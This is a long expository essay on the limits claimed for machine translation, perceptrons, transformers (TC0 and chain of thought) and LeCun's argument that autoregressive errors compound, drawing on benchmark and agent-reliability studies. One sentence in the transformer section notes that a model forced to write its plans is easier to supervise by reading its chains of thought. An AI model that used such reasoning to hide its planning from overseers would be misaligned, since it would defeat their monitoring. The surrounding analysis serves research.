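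In the same year the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government agencies funding the research. The committee sponsored a comparison in which three systems did significantly worse than three human translators on both intelligibility and informativeness. It also received a study that counted 7,573 errors in 200 pages of output from the US Air Force's system, or about 38 a page. In its 1966 report, the committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This claim was more careful than Bar-Hillel's because it was limited to what anyone could foresee.

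Hutchins faults the committee on other grounds, for treating the need for post-editing as a failure when translation agencies routinely revise human translations too, and for not evaluating the more theoretical research. Funding still fell, and the number of research groups in the United States dropped from ten in 1963 to three in 1968.

The route through word frequencies reopened around 1990, when researchers at IBM built a French-to-English system from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Given a French sentence $f$, the program searches for the English sentence $e$ that makes

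$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of the English sentence, which the program estimates by counting short sequences of words in English text. The second is the probability that a translator would turn that English into this French, which it estimates from existing translations. By Bayes' rule, the winning sentence is the most probable English original for the French. Weaver had proposed something close to this in 1947, when he wrote of treating a Russian article as English in a strange code. The counts are of the kind that Bar-Hillel had thought out of reach in 1951, but because they cover only a few words at a time, these systems often missed a clue further away.

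Neural networks replaced them in the mid-2010s. A neural system takes in a whole sentence, or now a whole document, and engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its output comes close to human translations. The large language models that now do much of the best translation are first trained on text of every kind, most of it unrelated to translation. Much of their information about boxes and playpens comes from that text.

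### Machines and professional translators today

Current language models choose the playpen sense of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence. This is weak evidence because the sentence has been a textbook example for decades and its solution is sure to be in the training data. A less famous case provides better evidence. In *More on AI Translation*, the blog languagehat (2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on a health insurance document containing the phrase "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for "Health Insurance Plan". An older version of Google Translate had produced Spanish for "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT got the phrase right, even without the rest of the document. It did less well with an advertisement that compared water pollution to "rubber duckies". The Spanish was correct, but the comparison depends on a toy iconic in the United States, and a colleague of Livingstone's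 from Mexico City had found a literal version bizarre.

Larger tests compare machines with professional translators. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports one round. The organisers chose texts they expected to be hard and hired professional annotators to mark errors in the translations. For 15 language pairs, the annotators also judged a human translation for comparison.

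The human translation ranked first alone in five of the 15 language pairs: from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese. It tied for first from English into Korean. In the other nine pairs, at least one machine did significantly better. The gaps could be wide in either direction, as these scores out of 100 show.

| Translation | Human translator | Best machine |
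|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The machines' win in Maasai means little because the annotators found nearly all the translations unusable and often disagreed with one another. Kocmi and colleagues also note that the human translators were professionals, but that nobody had edited their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require. The results therefore help compare machines with Bar-Hillel's standard, the average qualified translator, but don't show how machines compare with the best human work. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that human translations were in the top group for seven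 of 11 language pairs, though the two rounds used different languages.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that translation systems now beat the human reference translation on accuracy, which had long been their weak point. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes the test set for the 2026 round as much harder than an older one that the top systems have mostly solved. On the 2026 set, Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports scores of about 89 out of 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and almost 93 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Two language models assigned these scores, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, so its lead may be inflated.

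*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes another automatic judge, which ranked machine translations corrected by people at the top of the 2026 round and translations that people wrote from scratch in the middle. The judge may simply favor wording that stays close to the original. Still, Bar-Hillel recommended this combination of a machine draft and a human post-editor in 1960.

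### In Bar-Hillel's defence

As a forecast, Bar-Hillel's demonstration held up for about half a century. Josselson (1971), reviewing the field a decade later, wrote that people generally acknowledged fully automatic high-quality translation to be exceedingly difficult, if not impossible. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1971), published by the University of Texas, examined whether progress in linguistics and computing had made the goal, as Bar-Hillel defined it, a justifiable aim for research. Bar-Hillel contributed to the study, and by then he was stressing that quality is relative, since a translation may be good enough for one reader in one situation and useless to another.

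Bar-Hillel, or people who cited him, contributed to some of the slow progress that seemed to confirm his argument, because their criticism helped bring about cuts in research funding. But the cuts can't explain most of the delay, since the successful methods needed computers and collections of text that no amount of agency funding could have produced in the 1960s.

Bar-Hillel was also right that good translation requires knowledge of the world. Systems built from dictionaries and grammar rules never matched qualified translators across general text, and the systems that compete with translators today have absorbed a great deal of information about the world. Whether this is knowledge in the human sense doesn't matter here, because the goal was translation quality.

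His warning about mistakes hidden by fluent prose also still applies. Tencent's team examined 5,000 real-world translations by the predecessor of Hy-MT3 and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them and omissions or additions in 21%. *Hy-MT3* notes that such errors rarely make a translation less fluent. The new model made 43% fewer mistranslations, but a post-editor would still have many to find.

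One could go further and read Bar-Hillel's whole demonstration as an argument about machines that do not learn. Read that way, the argument was correct, and his remark about learning in the survey supports this reading. But the reading is hard to reconcile with his word "imaginable", and harder still with his 1962 article, where he considered learning machines and dismissed them.

### Listing the routes

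Bar-Hillel argued that good translation requires something machines cannot have, and arguments of this form are still common. We can check such an argument by listing every way a machine might acquire what the task requires and asking what evidence rules out each one.

The answers usually differ in strength. The inkstand sentences rule out methods that ignore word order. The remark that nobody has a serious proposal for machine inference rules out nothing permanently and needs rechecking whenever someone makes a proposal. Bar-Hillel's list omits learning about the world from text, although a single sentence in his 1951 paper mentions both ingredients, word statistics and learning machines. Any list may have a similar gap, so it should include a line for routes nobody has thought of yet. Only an impossibility proof, like Wantzel's for doubling the cube, can rule any of those out.

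An optimist has to go through the same list, because an approach that nobody has ruled out may still fail or take much longer than expected. Erwin Reifler, who led a large translation project in Seattle, believed in the late 1950s that researchers would soon solve the remaining linguistic problems for a number of important languages. He was relying on bigger dictionaries and better rules, and had no evidence that these would supply what the "pen" sentence requires. Someone who had chosen learning instead would have been right, but could not have told from the rudimentary machines of 1951 whether it would take five years or sixty.

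## Proved limits of perceptrons and transformers, and what they leave open

When Bar-Hillel dismissed learning machines in 1962, the best-known one was the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed. Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that networks of this kind cannot make some very simple distinctions, and many people concluded that all neural networks were a dead end. The theorems are correct, but they don't apply to networks with more layers, which later turned out to work well. A newer theorem sets limits on transformers, the networks behind language models, and is just as easy to overinterpret.

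### What a single layer cannot compute

A perceptron takes in a grid of points, each on or off. Fixed units each detect a simple feature of a few points, such as whether three particular points are all on. A final unit multiplies each fixed unit's output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the weights and the threshold, so the machine has a single layer of adjustable connections. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had 400 points and 512 fixed units, each connected to at most 40 points.

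In the smallest interesting case, the final unit receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, directly. It gives 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\theta$ is the threshold. Suppose we want it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0):&\quad 0 \le \theta\\
(1,0):&\quad w_1 > \theta\\
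(0,1):&\quad w_2 > \theta\\
(1,1):&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. By the first condition, $\theta$ is not negative, so $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$. Then $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives suitable weights. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

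| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A perceptron could also compute exclusive-or if one of its fixed units computed what the hidden unit computes. It could compute anything if a fixed unit computed the whole answer. Minsky and Papert therefore limited the number of points that any fixed unit may depend on. They called this limit the order of the perceptron and asked what order each task requires.

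Their best-known result concerns parity, which is whether the number of points that are on is odd. For two points this is exclusive-or. For $n$ points, parity requires order $n$, so at least one fixed unit must depend on every point in the grid. To see why, suppose a perceptron of order $k$ computes parity. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are on, so if we average the perceptron's total over all rearrangements, the average still computes parity. It depends only on the number $m$ of points that are on, and it is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. As $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, the average must cross the threshold $n$ times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least $n$, so $k$ must be at least $n$. The Mark 1 had only 40 connections per unit, so it could not have computed parity over its 400 points.

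Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its fixed units covers only a small region. Their proof uses four long figures that differ only at the two ends. The first figure is in pieces, and changing either end alone joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in pieces. This is exclusive-or again, and the same inequalities show that no such perceptron can compute it.

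David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a limitation that humans share was hardly an objection. But people can count the dots one at a time, which a perceptron can't do.

### A judgement about deeper networks

Minsky and Papert wrote only a few sentences about networks with several adjustable layers. A theorem guarantees that the perceptron's training procedure eventually finds correct weights if any exist, but they saw no reason to suppose that this or the perceptron's other virtues would carry over to more layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might yet discover "some powerful convergence theorem".

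This was a judgement, and they labelled it as one. It had some support, because researchers already knew that hidden units could compute exclusive-or but had found no good way to train them. Like Bar-Hillel's remark that nobody had a serious proposal for machine inference, it fairly described the field at the time and was bound to need rechecking.

Some neural network researchers were unimpressed by the proofs. Bernard Widrow, who had built machines similar to perceptrons at Stanford, told Olazaran that they were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was already working with more complicated networks. But the people working on those networks couldn't yet train them properly, so their optimism depended on someone finding a way to do it.

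### How far the book caused the decline

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* is usually said to have killed neural network research for more than a decade. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retells this story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are sent to kill Snow White. He admits that some hostility lay behind their research and that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field, but he says it demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks. Minsky had claimed a larger effect in 1981, when he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and "our book put a stop to those". He said this was because the book had solved all the easy problems and left students nothing to do.

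The dates don't fit this story very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved from neural networks to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Widrow had been applying his methods to antennas and telephone systems for several years by the time the book came out. Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in 1971.

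Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people took the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs from explicit symbols and rules, was on the rise. Symbolic AI had the funding and the authority, and it benefited from the belief that it had no serious rival.

The book can't have driven out people who left before it was published. However, its main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have done some of the damage before they were in print. One can say with confidence only that the book gave a mathematical justification for a retreat that was already under way.

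### What backpropagation changed

In a network with one adjustable layer, a wrong answer shows directly which weights to raise or lower. Hidden units are harder to train because the examples specify only the network's correct output, not what each hidden unit should do. Sharp thresholds make this worse because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output the same, which doesn't show whether to raise or lower that weight.

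Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. A small change in any weight $w$ then slightly changes the network's error $E$. The chain rule of calculus gives the rate of change for every weight, working backwards from the output layer, and training repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small step of size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

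Papert describes an early network that learned exclusive-or this way after 2,232 presentations, an average of 558 for each of the four possible inputs. He wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. The method has since worked for far larger networks, and engineers still use it to train language models.

Backpropagation trains deeper networks without a general guarantee of finding the right weights, so the theorem that Minsky and Papert thought might rescue such networks proved unnecessary. They had already explained that such a guarantee is worth little, because a machine that tried every possible setting would also find the right one eventually. The significant question, they wrote, is how fast a machine learns compared with trying every setting.

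### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that each layer lets every position draw on information from other positions, and that all positions do this in parallel. A longer input adds positions but no layers. If a problem requires a series of steps, each depending on the one before, the network has to fit them into the same number of layers however long the series is.

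Complexity theorists compare this with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial. A majority gate is a perceptron with equal weights, so a TC⁰ circuit is roughly a stack of perceptrons with a fixed number of layers. These circuits can do much less than an ordinary computer, but they can compute parity and multiply long numbers.

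Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering in one pass can't compute anything outside TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of bits in each stored value grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to record a position in the input.

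A finite automaton can track five different objects hidden under five cups through a long list of swaps and determine which object ends up under which cup. It has a fixed number of states, here the 120 possible arrangements, and each swap moves it from one state to another. Complexity theorists believe that no family of TC⁰ circuits can solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer that must answer in one pass can either. The same applies to determining whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets.

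The exclusive-or proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption like this one. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes the cups problem, although most experts strongly believe it does. The theorem also applies only as inputs grow without limit. For any particular length, a large enough transformer could solve the problem, and the theorem doesn't give the length at which a given model starts to fail. In 2025 the same two researchers showed that transformers can solve both problems if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers, so a deep network may manage fairly long inputs in one pass.

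### What written steps add

A language model normally makes many passes, because it adds each token it produces to its input and runs again. This lets it write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them to reach its answer. In the cups problem, it can write down the new arrangement after every swap, which is like counting the dots one at a time. Each pass then needs only a simple lookup to combine the latest arrangement with the next swap.

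Merrill and Sabharwal prove that this works for every finite automaton, with one written step per input symbol and one more for the answer. They extend the idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. The transformer writes down each change to the tape and uses attention, the mechanism that draws on other positions, to look up the latest change at the place it needs. If $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for the problems a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps on an input of length $n$, then

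$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

On the left are the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and on the right are those it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. The number of written steps makes a large difference:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
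| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and probably still not the one-way streets problem |
| About $n$ | Every finite automaton, including the cups, and anything a Turing machine can do in about $n$ steps |
| About $n^2$ | The one-way streets problem as well |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, with sharper attention than real ones have and a modified way of rescaling its numbers. But they don't depend entirely on precision that grows with the input. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues that writing out intermediate steps also lets transformers with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems.

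The number of steps can get very large. For an input of 10,000 tokens, $n^2$ is 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the one-way streets problem may need fewer steps than their construction uses, but they note that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical in general. Much of what written steps make possible in principle may therefore be infeasible.

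### One component or the whole system?

Both cases suggest asking whether a theorem applies to the whole system that people will use, or only to one component used in one way. Minsky and Papert's theorems apply to a single layer of adjustable weights, and adding a hidden unit is enough to overcome the simplest of these limits. The TC⁰ theorem applies to a single pass, so it doesn't show that language models can never keep track of a long series of changes. A model can write out intermediate steps, and often it can also use tools, for example by writing a short program for the cups problem and running it.

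The theorem applies in full when a model has to answer immediately, for example because someone has switched off its written reasoning to save time. It also limits how much a model can work out between one written token and the next. This matters to people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought, because a model that must write down its plans is easier to monitor.

Even with a polynomial number of written steps, a transformer can't solve problems that require more than polynomial time. The same limit applies to any ordinary computer that runs for a polynomial number of steps, so it isn't a reason to doubt language models in particular.

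Within their scope, these theorems are as final as Wantzel's proof that a cube cannot be doubled with compass and straightedge. They also help engineers see what to change, such as adding a layer to a perceptron or letting a transformer write out intermediate steps before it answers.

### Being able to represent a solution and finding it

Optimists can also misread the positive results. A proof that some setting of a transformer's weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. The same limit applies to the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use written steps effectively.

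Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how far models can learn to plan without writing out intermediate steps. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length start from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections between there and the end point. Each model was trained on problems of a single length and rewarded only for the final answer.

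A tiny transformer trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three steps. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing.

Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems of up to eight steps. The networks could evidently represent a strategy that worked at those lengths, but training on the longer problems did not find it. A likely reason is that training gave no credit for a partly correct strategy. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained even small transformers on a mix of short and long problems, and these models learned to plan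 at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the steps, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

Showing a learner the intermediate steps doesn't always make learning easy. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies what is in effect a perceptron that appends each output to its input and runs again. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning its behaviour from final answers alone is intractable in the worst case. If the training examples include every intermediate step, the task reduces to training an ordinary perceptron, which is easy. But if the examples come from two sources that reach the same answers by different correct steps, learning can become intractable again, even when each example is labelled with its source. The learner can imitate either source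 but may have no way to tell which one to imitate on a new question. The paper also gives an efficient method for learning from several sources, in which the learner chooses during training which examples to request from each.

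## LeCun's argument that a language model's errors must accumulate

Writing out intermediate steps lets a language model solve problems it can't solve in a single pass, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that these mistakes must accumulate until long answers are almost certainly wrong. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing an alternative to language models.

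### The formula

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they build on the tokens they have already written. LeCun put the argument in a 2023 post, which *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, reproduces. Let $e$ be the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01 and the answer has 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000. LeCun wrote that training can make $e$ smaller but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thought a solution would require non-autoregressive models that write just as fluently. He showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors"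 and the conclusion "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

LeCun's statements in 2026 vary in strength. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him as saying in June that better language models could be one path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way". That is a claim about time, and much weaker than "doomed". *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, covers an interview in which he said that language models cannot become reliable and safe, partly because nothing in autoregressive generation checks the output against the facts. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July.

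### Which assumption carries the conclusion

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same for every token, whatever came before, and that a model never recovers from an error. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts LeCun's 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, in which LeCun granted that the independence of errors is a strong assumption and Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

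Fridman's question matters more than the concession. If a model can't recover from errors, the probability that its answer is still correct can only fall as the answer gets longer, whether or not the errors are independent. A varying error rate changes how fast this probability falls, but it levels off above zero only if the error rate shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (*Beyond Exponential Decay*, 2025) suggest that something like this happens, because only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured the error rates in their model together, so this is a hypothesis.

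Correcting errors has a much larger effect. Suppose a model still gets 1% of its tokens wrong but corrects 99% of these errors. The effective error rate is then 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.90.

| Errors repaired | Effective error rate | Correct after 1,000 tokens | Correct after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
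| 90% | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

LeCun is right that if some fixed share of errors can never be repaired, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. But the length required depends on how often errors are repaired, and the formula doesn't include that rate.

If a model can also go back and repair old errors, the probability that its answer is correct may not approach zero. If a correct answer goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a wrong one is repaired with probability $r$, then in the long run the answer is correct with probability $r/(e+r)$. This is about 98% for $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.5$. Real tasks probably lie between the case where every error can be repaired and the case where none can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model with three states (clean, contaminated and failed) in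 which an agent can repair a contaminated state but not a failed one. With its illustrative numbers, a 3% chance of contamination per step and a 5% chance that contamination turns into failure, the long-run failure rate is 3% per step without recovery. A 50% chance of recovery per step reduces it to about 0.26%.

LeCun's phrase about leaving the tree of correct answers makes it easy to overlook the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, then corrects this to 102. If only the final result counts, the model never left the tree, because it could still reach a correct answer. An early objection, in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, was that models correct themselves this way when they reason in writing, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

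One could reply that an "exit" means a mistake from which no correct answer is reachable. Exits are then permanent by definition and the formula holds, but $e$ is no longer the rate of ordinary mistakes, and LeCun gives no evidence that it is anywhere near 1%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a similar decay and states its assumptions more explicitly than LeCun does. It assumes that past and new errors add up, and it counts an error as fatal only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot return to the target.

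So the argument has the same problem as "predicting text is not thinking". If the premise is only that models make mistakes, it is obviously true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion follows if the mistakes are permanent, but anyone who expects language models to succeed will deny that they are. The argument begs the question unless there is independent evidence about whether models recover from their mistakes.

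### Ord's half-life

In 2025 there was some. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives tasks to AI agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools, and times skilled people on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that the results fitted a very simple rule fairly well. For each minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

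$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with $T_{50}$ as the half-life. It is also LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under this rule, an agent can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = 0.32\,T_{50}$, so the tasks an agent can do with 80% reliability are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For 90% the fraction is about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, but the difference is within the margin of error.

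Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This strongly supports LeCun's argument, although it concerns the agents of early 2025 and not every autoregressive model. People also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. With a constant rate of failure, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on the twelve-hour tasks.

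Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added a second parameter, $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the old rule, and with a smaller $k$ the rate of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ to be significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% expected under the old rule, but its 80% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about eleven to one.

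The measured failure rate can fall as agents work longer even if they don't get better at recovering from errors. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and Ord warned in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a falling rate even if the rate within each task is constant.

### From one hour to 27

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now succeed half the time on tasks up to 27 hours long, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

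Under the constant-rate rule, the chance of failing per minute of human work has dropped from about 1.1% to about 0.04%. A time horizon reflects only unrepaired failures, so it can't be used to determine whether agents make fewer errors or repair more of them. An agent that makes serious errors in 1% of its steps and repairs 96% of those errors has the same horizon as one that makes them in 0.04% of its steps and repairs none. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the earlier growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, so the error rate and the repair rate probably both changed. Either way, the improvement did not require abandoning autoregressive models.

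*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that LeCun's own formula predicts fast growth of this kind. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, it completes half of all tasks of length $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The model can therefore handle tasks ten times longer after an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short questions.

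METR's numbers don't show how long a task can be if a model has to succeed at it 99% of the time, as a lot of useful work requires. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, and the version with $k = 0.6$ implies about a minute and a half. METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than his. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right, since they depend on the part of the curve with the least data.

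The tasks also have answers that can be checked automatically, which everyday work often doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents were completing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A constant error rate would predict a steeper drop, from 46% to about 21%. But the 50% horizon for this work would be around three hours or less, far below 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

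### Watching errors accumulate

Several groups have examined the errors directly instead of inferring them from success rates. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

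Its error rate was also rising. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The models seem to have picked up the pattern of making mistakes from their earlier answers, and larger models did so too. LeCun's formula wrongly assumes a constant error rate for these models, and they do worse than it predicts.

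Prompting models to reason in writing did not remove the effect. But it disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to think before answering. These models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. In a separate test, GPT-5 could do up to 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. That is one unrepaired error in about 10,000 steps, the same rate as in the 99% row of the table above.

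The evidence is less favorable for tasks more complicated than adding numbers. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step. Errors in software engineering were far from independent, since a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

This clustering can make error-free runs more common. With those two rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If the errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs would contain none, but because they cluster, about 42% do.

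The agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, where agents work in a terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test exposes a programming error even when the agent has overlooked it, and a passing test confirms the repair. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

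Other results from late 2026 also show limited recovery. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B repaired about 19% of its faulty steps. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that repaired all their errors finished 60.0% of their tasks, and agents that repaired none finished 20.6%. Agents that repaired only some did no better than those that repaired none, at 18.0%, though the tasks with errors left over may have been harder.

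These figures are all well short of 99%. They can't go straight into the formula, because Rahman and colleagues count only decisions that an agent commits to, not mistakes it corrects while still reasoning. But they show that the 99% in the example was chosen for illustration, and that an agent with no tests or error messages to react to may behave much more as LeCun describes. LeCun makes a related point in the interview that 鉅亨網 covered, saying that models are most reliable at programming because people can check code afterwards.

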